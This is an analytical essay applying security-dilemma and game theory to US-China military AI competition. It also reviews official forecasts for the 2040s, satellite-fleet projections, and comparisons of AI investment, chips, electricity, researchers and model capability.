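# US-China competition in AI and robotics and its military consequences in the 2040s

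## What is a security dilemma, and why apply it to the United States and China?

The United States and China lead the world in developing AI, and both governments are building it into their armed forces. Qi (2026) observes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both see AI as a key factor in the future balance of military power. Each therefore has reason to treat the other's progress as a danger. This can lead to what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another less secure, so the other responds in kind. The idea grew out of arguments about battleships, railways and nuclear missiles, which are still the easiest cases to learn it from.

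### How a defensive step becomes a threat

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He derived it from anarchy, which in the study of international relations means that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements or rescue them. Groups under anarchy must worry about attack, so they gather power to escape the power of others. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power, in what Herz called a "vicious circle".

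Uncertainty about other states' intentions is enough to create a security dilemma, even if no state wants conquest. This uncertainty is hard to remove. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the article that gave the theory its standard form, Jervis (1978) pointed out that even a government committed to peace cannot bind its successors. Leaders and opportunities change, so a cautious state focuses on what its neighbor's forces could do rather than on its neighbor's stated aims.

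Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain depended on trade and needed a fleet large enough to keep the shipping lanes open. But a fleet that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British tended to miss that the Royal Navy could already threaten German colonies and trade in any quarrel, whatever Britain intended.

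(Private life is easier. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms nobody but burglars.)

### Two games, and why the difference matters

Whether two states in this position can stop depends on what each would gain by arming. Suppose states A and B each choose to arm or hold back without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are A's payoffs, from 4 for its best outcome to 1 for its worst, and B's payoffs are symmetric.

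| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| A arms, B holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back, B arms | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, A most prefers to be armed while B is not. If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both arm and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both holding back.

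The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau in which a group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who runs after a rabbit gets the rabbit but leaves the rest with nothing. Just as every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, A would now rather see both sides hold back than be the only one armed. A does best to hold back if B holds back and to arm if B arms. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

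Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. In the stag hunt, holding back earns A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Arming earns an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is greater than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for arming, so arming is better by 1 at every value of *p*.

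Whether reassurance can work therefore depends on the game. Inspections, public promises and small unilateral cuts reassure by raising *p*, which can change what A does in a stag hunt but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where an A that trusted B completely would still arm, expecting to catch B unarmed. Restraint there requires different payoffs or repeated play. Jervis notes that when the prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, it can be analyzed much like a stag hunt. Dividing a large bargain into many small ones also helps, since each side can check the other's conduct as it goes and loses little if the other cheats.

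Even in a stag hunt, A may not trust B enough to hold back. Suppose A would be destroyed if it held back while B armed, making that outcome worth −5 to A instead of 1. A will then hold back only if *p* exceeds seven eighths, although it still likes mutual restraint best. Jervis regards this fear of exploitation as the strongest force behind the dilemma. A hunter who will starve tonight without food takes the rabbit, however much he trusts his friends, whereas a state that could survive a betrayal can wait to see what its rival does.

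Officials do not always consider all four outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway toward the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favored building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

### Offense, defense and telling them apart

Jervis then asked when one state's gain in security really does come at another's expense, and found that two variables matter most.

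One factor is the offense-defense balance, or how easy it is to attack and take something compared with defending it, given the technology and geography. Oceans and mountains favor the defender. So did the bad roads of Afghanistan, which the British statesman Arthur Balfour valued because they kept Russia's larger army away from India. If a dollar of defense offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, each state can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race subsides. If a dollar of offense buys more, both sides' spending keeps rising, which is why Richardson's mathematical theory of arms races fits the years before 1914 well. The balance also affects timing in a crisis. If striking first brings a large advantage, even a government that wants peace has a reason not to wait.

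Nuclear weapons complicate this because there is no good defense against them. But if a state can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, attacking it is pointless. Jervis therefore treats this ability, called second-strike capability, as equivalent to a strong defense.

The other variable is distinguishability, which for Jervis means how far an observer can tell offensive from defensive capabilities. A fort cannot be used to invade another country, but most weapons are harder to classify. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at, and some cases support him. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem clearly defensive. Jervis grants the hard cases but thinks observers can often judge whether offensive or defensive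 use predominates. When they can, peaceful states can recognize one another by what they buy, and other states can take an aggressor's purchases as a warning.

Combining the two variables yields four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Severe dilemma. Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Milder dilemma. Nuclear rivals with well-protected land-based missiles |
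| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Missile submarines that an enemy can hunt down (hypothetical) | Neither problem. Missile submarines that nobody can find |

Before 1914, governments believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization, and each knew that the others believed it too. Land-based missiles make for a calmer rivalry if each carries one warhead and sits in a hardened silo, because an attacker must use more than one missile to destroy one and so gains nothing by striking first. This is true even though a rival can infer little about a country's plans from its stockpile, since the same missiles can be aimed at cities in retaliation or at the enemy's missiles in a first strike.

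The two purposes are easier to tell apart with submarines. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they could not find other submarines. Finding submarines takes anti-submarine forces, so a state could show restraint by not building them. If such forces worked well, a state might want them for its own protection and not see why they alarmed its rival. Jervis thought this unlikely and gave no historical example of it.

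Pre-war Europe also fits a second category in the table, because trenches and machine guns had in fact given the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if leaders had understood this, they could have been in the safest of the four situations. Instead, they acted on mistaken beliefs about the balance between offense and defense. Governments are in much the same position with weapons that no great power has yet used against another, because they have little more than beliefs to guide them.

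### When concessions help and when they invite attack

The discussion so far has assumed that both states want only to be safe. A government in a rivalry cannot assume this about the other side, so scholars use one model for a rival that wants only safety and another for a rival that wants more. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, drawing on Jervis's earlier work, describes the models as similar in kind but opposite in substance. Both explain war as a result of misperception, in which a state adopts a policy because it falsely believes the policy will make the other side comply.

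In the spiral model, the mistake is to apply too much pressure, which leads to repeated rounds of arming and response that leave both sides more armed and less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, an article by the political scientist Charles Glaser, calls the security dilemma the model's "rational foundation", because states that seek only security can start a spiral. The spiral gets worse when a state fails to understand another's fear. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, whether a country that planned no attack had anything to fear from the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed that it did not, and said that any country that objected should recall the proverb about the guilty who flee when no one is chasing them. By that reasoning, the United States could not tell a frightened Soviet Union from an aggressive one, since both would object.

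In the deterrence model, the mistake is applying too little pressure, because the other side wants to change the existing order, reads concessions as weakness and asks for more. Britain in the 1930s is the usual example. Its leaders, anxious not to repeat 1914, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis says the policy was well designed for a Germany content with the existing order, but that it "helped destroy Europe".

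Each model's remedy would be disastrous if the other model were correct, so the diagnosis matters, but behavior alone seldom settles it. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, illustrates the difficulty with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At first sight, each superpower was only trying to hold the other in check. Later research suggested that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on West Berlin, which looks offensive. But he wanted that pressure largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which looks defensive. Jervis adds that reassurance does not resolve a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but technology, shifting power or their own high demands put it out of reach.

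Realists, who assume that states must secure their own survival because no government stands above them, disagree about how often reassurance can work. Defensive realists such as Glaser hold that states mainly want security and can have it without threatening others when defense is strong and intentions are readable. The offensive realist John Mearsheimer replies that no state can ever be sure of another's intentions, so the safest course is to gain as much power as possible. Offensive realists also doubt that the offense-defense balance explains much, since most weapons can be used for both attack and defense. If offensive realists are right, two great powers will compete hard even if neither initially wanted to expand.

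According to power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), war becomes most likely when a dissatisfied rising state approaches the strength of the dominant one. This contradicts the older belief that an even balance keeps the peace. The dominant state may prefer to fight while it still leads, because the rising state cannot credibly promise to behave well once it is stronger. Graham Allison popularized the argument as the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison counted sixteen such transitions in the past five centuries, twelve of which ended in war, though historians dispute how he chose and classified them.

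### How scholars apply the theory to AI

Chinese and American writers both use this vocabulary for AI. The most explicit Chinese statement comes from Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, credits Herz with four defining elements:

1. an anarchic environment, with no authority that can regulate states or protect them;
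2. mutual suspicion and fear, arising from uncertainty about intentions;
3. competitive measures that states adopt to protect themselves;
4. less security for everyone as a result.

Xiao then applies them to the United States and China. No binding international treaty governs AI. Each country suspects the other. Chinese programs such as the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" made Washington fear for its leadership, while Beijing sees American export controls (government limits on selling technology, such as advanced chips, to another country) as an attempt to contain it. As evidence of competitive self-protection, Xiao points to a worldwide turn toward protectionist and security-minded policy. The evidence that everyone has ended up less secure is the weakest. Xiao cites two reports of widespread insecurity, an American defense survey and the Munich Security Report, but a general feeling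 of insecurity could have many causes besides AI.

The essay answers a paper by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and two other replies in the same exchange are relevant to the theory. Sun Chenghao sees signs of an "intelligentized arms race" that could push states into a spiral. (Intelligentization is the Chinese armed forces' term for building AI into weapons, command and planning.) Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, takes up distinguishability, which for Jervis meant whether an observer can tell defense from attack. Kahl applies it to telling civilian systems from military ones and AI from non-AI, and finds both difficult. Software with military uses may sit in civilian networks as well as military ones, and an outsider can hardly tell which military drones or satellites carry AI.

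Others disagree about which game the two countries are playing. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri 2026) calls military AI a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that beats the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, would be a stag hunt, because the winner would also risk war, loss of control over the system and the ruin of its own democracy. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 to each state if both hold back, 2 to a state that races alone, 1 to each if both race and 0 to a state that holds back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees better than a one in nine chance that its rival will. The threshold is low because the paper assigns so little value to winning, and someone who expects more from victory would choose different payoffs. The paper also gives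 an example that favors racing, in which the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if the United States held back.

American writers also disagree about how much the United States stands to lose. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a case for restraint on the ground that nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure even if China pursues dominance in AI. In Jervis's terms, such a state can safely wait and see. The National Institute for Public Policy, another American think tank, has published the opposite view, that Washington has been far too slow to recognize China's "revisionist intentions". Revisionist states want to change the existing order or borders, and anyone who counts China among them is using the deterrence model, in which reassurance is a mistake.

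## What can be known now about the 2040s?

Governments planning for the 2040s cannot know whether China will want only safety or something more, or what weapons it will have. But some things about the decade are already settled, and others follow from weapons that governments are buying or targets they have announced. The rest is scenario-writing and guesswork, which can look just as reliable in an official document.

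### People and machines that already exist

The firmest evidence is about people. Nearly everyone who will turn 18 by the end of 2044 is already alive, so the supply of recruits for the first half of the decade is fixed, apart from deaths and migration. That supply affects China's interest in robots, because its population is shrinking. A general aged 55 in 2045 is 36 today and probably a mid-ranking officer. National leaders are harder to predict. The Department of the Air Force (2024), in a report to Congress on what the department should look like in 2050, calls it "all but certain" that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin will be out of power by then. Xi would turn 87 in 2040. We can only guess what his successors will want, a problem Jervis raised when he wrote that no government can bind the next one.

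Large weapons are the next easiest to predict because they last so long. The Air Force expects to have a substantial fleet of B-21 bombers by 2050 and to have retired its Minuteman III nuclear missiles, whose replacement, Sentinel, is still in development. The Navy designed its Columbia-class missile submarines to serve for 42 years and its Ford-class aircraft carriers for about 50, so both will be in service throughout the 2040s unless they are sunk or scrapped. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) puts the usual time from concept to first operational use of a major American weapon at about two decades. Many of the large weapons of 2045 must therefore already exist at least as concepts. AI matters most in drones and software, but these are replaced much faster, so we can learn little about them from a list of bombers and submarines.

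### The dates China has set

China has set three target dates for its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The first is 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding, a goal Xi Jinping made public in October 2020 (The Tribune, *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report*, 2026). Xi had already told the 2017 Communist Party congress that the PLA would basically complete its modernization by 2035 and become a "world-class" force by the middle of the century. In practice, the last date means 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

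The fullest official American reading of these goals is the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress from what used to be the Department of Defense. According to the department, the PLA must by 2027 be capable of three things:

- "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan;
- "strategic counterbalance" against the United States in nuclear and other strategic fields;
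- "strategic deterrence and control" of other countries in the region.

The department takes this to mean that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Even if China gains that ability, it may decide not to start a war.

China's military goals get vaguer the further away they are. The 2027 goal includes specific opponents. For 2035, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) highlights the department's judgment that China aims to build six more aircraft carriers by then, for a total of nine. The 2049 goal is little more than to be "world-class" and able to "fight and win". The 2040s fall between the last two dates, and their one checkpoint concerns space, where the US Space Force believes that China has set 2040 as its date for matching American power.

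A target date also commits a country less than building a ship does. It influences spending and careers, but a government can miss it, or redefine it and declare success. Erickson's highlights include widespread removals of Chinese generals and admirals and the sinking of a new type of submarine at the pier before its sea trials. Either kind of problem could delay the PLA.

### Scenarios, with and without odds

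Forecasters mostly write scenarios, not predictions, for the world around these forces. The best-known set is in *Global Trends 2040* (2021), by the National Intelligence Council, the part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies. The council started from slow-moving trends (demographics, the environment, economics and technology) and considered how societies and states might respond to them. The chapter *Scenarios for 2040* draws this together and sorts the possible futures by how severe the global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize.

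The US-China rivalry largely shapes three of the five scenarios. In "Renaissance of Democracies", the United States leads a revival of democracy. In "A World Adrift", China is the leading state but not globally dominant. In "Competitive Coexistence", both countries prosper while competing for leadership of a divided world. The rivalry is less central in the other two scenarios, which start from more severe shocks. In "Separate Silos", globalization breaks down and countries shelter in economic and security blocs, and in "Tragedy and Mobilization", environmental disasters set off revolutionary change from below.

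The council did not assign probabilities to its scenarios. They can help a government check whether a policy would still make sense under different conditions, but they are not evidence of which conditions will occur.

In *China's Grand Strategy* (2020), Scobell, Burke, Cooper and colleagues at RAND, an institute that does much of its work for the US military, assessed how much of China's own plans for diplomacy, the economy, science and the armed forces Beijing could carry out by 2050. They described four outcomes. A "triumphant" China achieves nearly everything, an "ascendant" one achieves much of it, a "stagnant" one misses its long-term goals, and in an "imploding" China the regime itself is in danger. They thought the ascendant and stagnant outcomes most plausible, because triumph would take thirty years without a serious setback and collapse seemed unlikely under a leadership that had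 so far been good at surviving crises. But those two outcomes would pose very different military problems, so a planner who accepts the ranking still faces most of the uncertainty.

### What the American services expect

Armed services make more definite forecasts because they have to decide what to buy. Congress ordered the Air Force's 2050 report in 2023, and the department estimated its cost at about $20,200 in staff time. The report describes the capabilities the country will probably want but does not include a plan for acquiring them. It states a baseline and labels departures from it "wildcards".

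In the baseline, China remains autocratic and grows more slowly, but it builds nuclear forces comparable to those of the United States and Russia and can challenge the United States globally by 2050. Arms control does not limit the major powers. Taiwan's status "may or may not be resolved", and if it is, China will have other quarrels with its neighbors. The department is confident that vehicles that operate themselves will be normal on land, at sea, in the air and in space. It is less sure about AI, and says outright that nobody knows how far the technology will advance in 25 years. (Some forecasters expect AI to surpass human experts long before 2050, which would upset most of this baseline.)

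It nevertheless concludes firmly that the United States will either give computers more authority as they improve or fall behind adversaries who adapt faster. Like the British railway memorandum of 1903, this argument leaves out the case in which both sides hold back. The department also warns that satellites are easy to watch and hard to protect, which could give a "destabilizing" advantage to whoever moves first. In Jervis's terms, attack would then have the advantage in space.

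The Space Force published its *Future Operating Environment 2040* in April 2026. According to the Washington Times (2026), the service envisions a long, low-level, undeclared conflict in which China meddles covertly in orbit and jams satellites in ways that look like natural interference. The service compares the period to the years before 1914. It also expects that "defensive adjustments create new attack surfaces", which is close to describing a security dilemma. Some of its other predictions are much more speculative, such as materials that would hide satellites like "invisibility cloaks" and brain-computer links that would cut some decisions from minutes to milliseconds.

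According to Defense One's *Space Force's 2040 vision* (2026), the Space Force assumes that no major war, such as a US-China clash over Taiwan, will remake the international system before 2040. The Air Force report likewise assumes that today's divisions between the powers will last. These assumptions are reasonable for planning, but because the forecasts start from them, neither document is evidence that the two countries will still be rivals in 2045 or will have avoided war until then.

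A third document shows how much a forecast depends on who writes it. In July 2026 US Space Command, which would direct a war in space using forces that the Space Force trains, issued its own assessment of 2040. According to Breaking Defense's *Space war 2040* (2026), Space Command stresses the danger to ground stations, which the Space Force hardly mentions, and pays much more attention to the region between the Earth and the Moon. Its commander, General Stephen Whiting, cited the recent fighting in the Middle East as proof that ground sites are at risk. An official at the command said that the two documents were complementary and that the staffs had coordinated. But Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, called Space Command's paper "a warfighting concept dressed as a futures document" that reveals more about the command's outlook today than about 2040.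 The differences between the two documents support her view, since they reflect each organization's job and the latest war.

### Thirty thousand satellites

In a Space Force projection reported in Breaking Defense's *Space Force 2040* (2026), the American fleet grows from 7,291 satellites in 2025 to 30,246 in 2040, and the Chinese fleet grows from 1,871 to 20,913.

If a fleet grows at the same rate *g* every year for 15 years, it grows by a factor of (1 + *g*)¹⁵ overall. The American fleet grows 4.15-fold, which takes about 10 percent a year, and the Chinese fleet grows 11.2-fold, which takes about 17.5 percent. The table shows how the 2040 totals change if those rates are off by three percentage points.

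| | 2025 baseline | Implied growth per year | 2040, growth 3 points lower | 2040, as projected | 2040, growth 3 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,291 | 9.9% | about 20,000 | 30,246 | about 45,300 |
| China | 1,871 | 17.5% | about 14,200 | 20,913 | about 30,500 |

Growth three percentage points below the projected rate would cut either country's 2040 satellite total by about a third, and growth three points above it would raise the total by about half. If American growth ran three points low and Chinese growth three points high, China would have 50% more satellites than the United States. If the projected rates continued after 2040, China would overtake the United States in about 2046. That date is too uncertain to plan around, because a small change in either rate would move it by years.

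The baselines are uncertain too. Breaking Defense describes the Space Force's figure of 7,291 American satellites as a count of government satellites, while Defense One says it includes commercial ones. The tracking company Look Up, whose figures appear in Trade and Industry Development's *Survey Says Orbital Traffic Surges* (2025), counted 9,641 active American satellites on October 1, 2025. Of these, 8,366 belonged to SpaceX's Starlink internet network, which leaves only 1,275 for everyone else, including the government, so Defense One must be right. The Space Force's figure must also be old, since it is close to the 7,468 that Look Up's numbers imply for the autumn of 2024.

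Since then the American fleet has grown faster than projected. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026) lists 11,195 active Starlink satellites on November 18, 2026. Starlink alone could reach the projected national total by growing about 7 percent a year from that level, while the American fleet grew by 29 percent in the year to October 2025.

The Chinese baseline, by contrast, is too high. Look Up counted 1,102 active Chinese satellites in October 2025, and the Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) puts China's total at 1,506 in mid-2026, well below the 1,871 that the Space Force gives for 2025. The counts may use different definitions, such as when a satellite is considered dead. To get from 1,506 to the projected 20,913 by the end of 2040, China's fleet would have to grow by about 20 percent a year. That is possible. China hopes to make 140 launches in 2026 and has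 begun two large communications networks, with 368 satellites launched by June. Its fleet also grew by 25 percent in the year to October 2025, but the American fleet grew faster, so China was falling further behind in the year from which the Space Force projects it to catch up.

Together, the baselines understate the American lead, putting it at about four to one, while Look Up's count puts it at nearly nine to one. The projection also depends heavily on one company's launch schedule, which makes it a poor guide to military strength, although armed forces do use commercial networks.

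### How earlier forecasts did

Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army's research laboratory, ran the most relevant test of long-range military forecasts. They collected 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions they felt qualified to judge, from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as achieved if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested it, put it on sale or fielded it experimentally.

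The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Predictions about weapons that hit targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50. An earlier study by Albright found a similar split in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computing and communications were right, compared with less than half of those in other fields. Albright attributed this to the fact that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

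There are good reasons to think the 0.76 is too high. The researchers excluded vague predictions and naval, air and nuclear technology, and they dropped the forecasters' caveats. They also did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call perhaps their most profound limitation. Their list includes one prediction that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun and another that no ground or air platform would have one, so one of the two was likely to score well whatever happened. The test was also lenient about timing. When Fye and colleagues required an event to happen near the predicted year (within six years either way for a 20-year forecast), only 14 percent of forecasts with horizons over ten years passed.

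This record suggests that the 2040 and 2050 documents are more reliable on networks, sensors and targeting software than on new kinds of weapon, and that hardly any of their dates can be trusted. For example, two of the 1990s sources expected that by 2020 aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft. The Air Force now thinks lasers and similar weapons will probably be powerful enough to disable large numbers of satellites by 2050.

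Political forecasts are harder to score, because many are only claims that something might happen. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, notes in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that earlier editions of *Global Trends* raised the possibility of pandemics and more migration. The 2008 edition, which looked ahead to 2025, described a new respiratory disease that might emerge in China. But it also judged that Korea would probably be unified by 2025, at least as a confederation. Anyone who had planned the defense of East Asia on that basis would have been badly wrong, and a forecast for the 2040s would be most valuable on questions like this one.

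### Who still makes the forecasts

When an armed service forecasts danger, it is also making a case for its budget. The Space Force published its view of 2040 alongside a plan to double its personnel within ten years, and in the same month as a record budget request. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Lays Out Vision For What It Thinks It Needs* quotes the service's warning that adversaries "will leave us behind" without enough US investment. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary behind the 2050 report, told an audience days before leaving office that the country needed a "much more powerful Space Force", according to *Air Force Secretary Kendall's Parting Advice* (2025).

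A service's interest in a forecast does not make the forecast false. Satellite operators know a good deal about the threats to their satellites, and General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, asked readers to "debate our assumptions" and said that some would prove wrong. Kendall declined to give aircraft numbers for 2050, which he called "almost impossible to do with any kind of accuracy" in remarks in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force 2050*. The interest is more likely to affect what a service chooses to emphasize. The errors in the satellite baselines favor the Space Force, although old data and loose definitions could also explain them.

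Forecasts from an office with no equipment to buy would be a useful check on the military's, but the US government has closed the office that came closest to providing them. In August 2025 ODNI announced the end of the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote *Global Trends*. ODNI said that a draft of the next edition had violated professional standards to push a political agenda against the president's priorities. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, citing the New York Times, reports that former officials gave a different reason: the draft's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. The series usually looks twenty years ahead, so that edition would have extended to about 2045. Without it, the newest official US forecasts of the 2040s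 come from the military services, which expect to fight in that decade.

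## What are the two countries investing in AI and robotics, and what will last?

In 2025 American investors put about 23 times as much private money into AI as Chinese investors did, while Chinese factories installed about nine times as many industrial robots as American factories did. The two countries' military forces in the 2040s will depend on what their economies can build by then, so today's investments will matter only if what they pay for lasts 15 or 20 years or helps produce whatever replaces it.

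### Private money and state plans

The ratio of 23 to 1 comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). It puts US private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion, and CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* puts China's at $12.4 billion. These totals cover money that investors put into AI companies, but leave out most of what the largest technology companies spend from their own revenue. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned roughly $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on data centers.

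The Chinese totals leave out much of the state's money, so The Next Web (2026) cautions that the ratio may overstate the difference. China's governments invest through "guidance funds", which work like state-run venture capital. Beraja and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in Artificial Intelligence*, traced about $184 billion from such funds to AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or $8 billion a year on average. Adding $8 billion to the Chinese total would still leave the United States ahead by about 14 to 1. A newer national fund plans to invest 1 trillion yuan in robotics and other high technology, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The money is spread over 20 years, which comes to about $7 billion a year. Chinese firms also benefit from cheap land, cheap power and bank loans. Nobody has a good total for these, but it would have to be enormous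 to close the gap.

The federal government spends far less on AI than American investors do. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, a fourteenth of what private investors spent in 2025 alone. This total understates the government's part because it excludes the $39 billion that Congress set aside in 2022 to subsidize chip factories. But the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 relied mainly on speeding up permits and removing regulations so that companies would build. This approach can raise huge sums quickly, but investors can withdraw them just as quickly if profits disappoint.

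China's leaders set priorities in five-year plans, which guide ministries, state banks and provincial governments. According to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the 15th plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts robotics at the center of the industrial system and directs AI research toward physical uses. A companion policy, "AI Plus", issued by the State Council in August 2025, aims to spread AI through the existing economy, with more than 90 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030. Chinese policy therefore puts more weight on using AI widely than on owning the best model. But the current plan will expire long before the 2040s. Beijing will write three more before 2045, and we don't know who will lead China when it writes the 18th, for 2041 to 2045.

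### Chips, data centers and electricity

Nobody publishes a full count of either country's compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialized chips. The partial measures available all put the United States ahead. MeriTalk, reporting on the Stanford survey, gives 5,427 American data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, but some of them hold few or no AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in Epoch's database of AI supercomputers and China had about 15 percent. The database covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers.

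The difference between individual companies can be larger. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites an estimate that one leading American laboratory has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what the Chinese company DeepSeek has. DeepSeek is small compared with Alibaba or ByteDance, so the national ratio is probably much lower than 36.

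The American lead in chips is mainly in design. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the most widely used AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and Taiwan produces about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC has also made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, though on a much smaller scale. A large part of America's advantage in compute therefore depends on factories about 100 miles from the Chinese coast, on an island that Beijing claims.

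China makes far fewer advanced chips but makes them at home. Huawei designs them and the foundry SMIC manufactures them without the most advanced lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. In June 2025 a senior US Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei planned a large increase for 2026. How far China gets without those lithography machines is probably the most important open question about its compute in the 2040s. It can't be predicted from the 2025 figures, because 15 years is long enough to develop such a machine.

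China's position in electricity is much stronger. In 2025 it generated more than 10,000 terawatt-hours, over twice the American total, and added more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity, against about 53 in the United States. Most of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants, but the difference is still very large. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centers worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, 45 percent of it in the United States and 25 percent in China. If China had the chips, its data centers could use several times as much electricity without straining its grid. American companies have the chips but often wait years for a grid connection.

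### Skilled people

AI researchers stay useful for longer than chips do. A researcher who is 30 now will be 49 in 2045 and may be running a laboratory. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at a leading AI conference, found that 47 percent of top-tier researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 18 percent in the United States. But 42 percent worked in the United States and only 28 percent in China. The American lead in AI has therefore depended partly on people who studied at Chinese universities.

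The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, according to The Next Web's report on the Stanford survey. China leads in the number of papers, citations and patents, MeriTalk notes, but CIW adds that American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents. Of the AI measures compared here, the movement of young researchers may tell us most about the 2040s, because those who stay in China will train the next generation there.

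### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests of ability. Chinese models reached the same level an average of seven months later, with gaps of four to 14 months in data through December 2025.

A US government test had a similar result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were only two months old.

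The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. On public exams in mathematics and science, V4 came within a few points of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a software test that CAISI had kept private, and 32 percent to 71 on a set of hacking challenges. Public questions can leak into training data, so I would normally trust the private test more, but CAISI is a government agency grading a rival country's product. As precautions, it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public exam.

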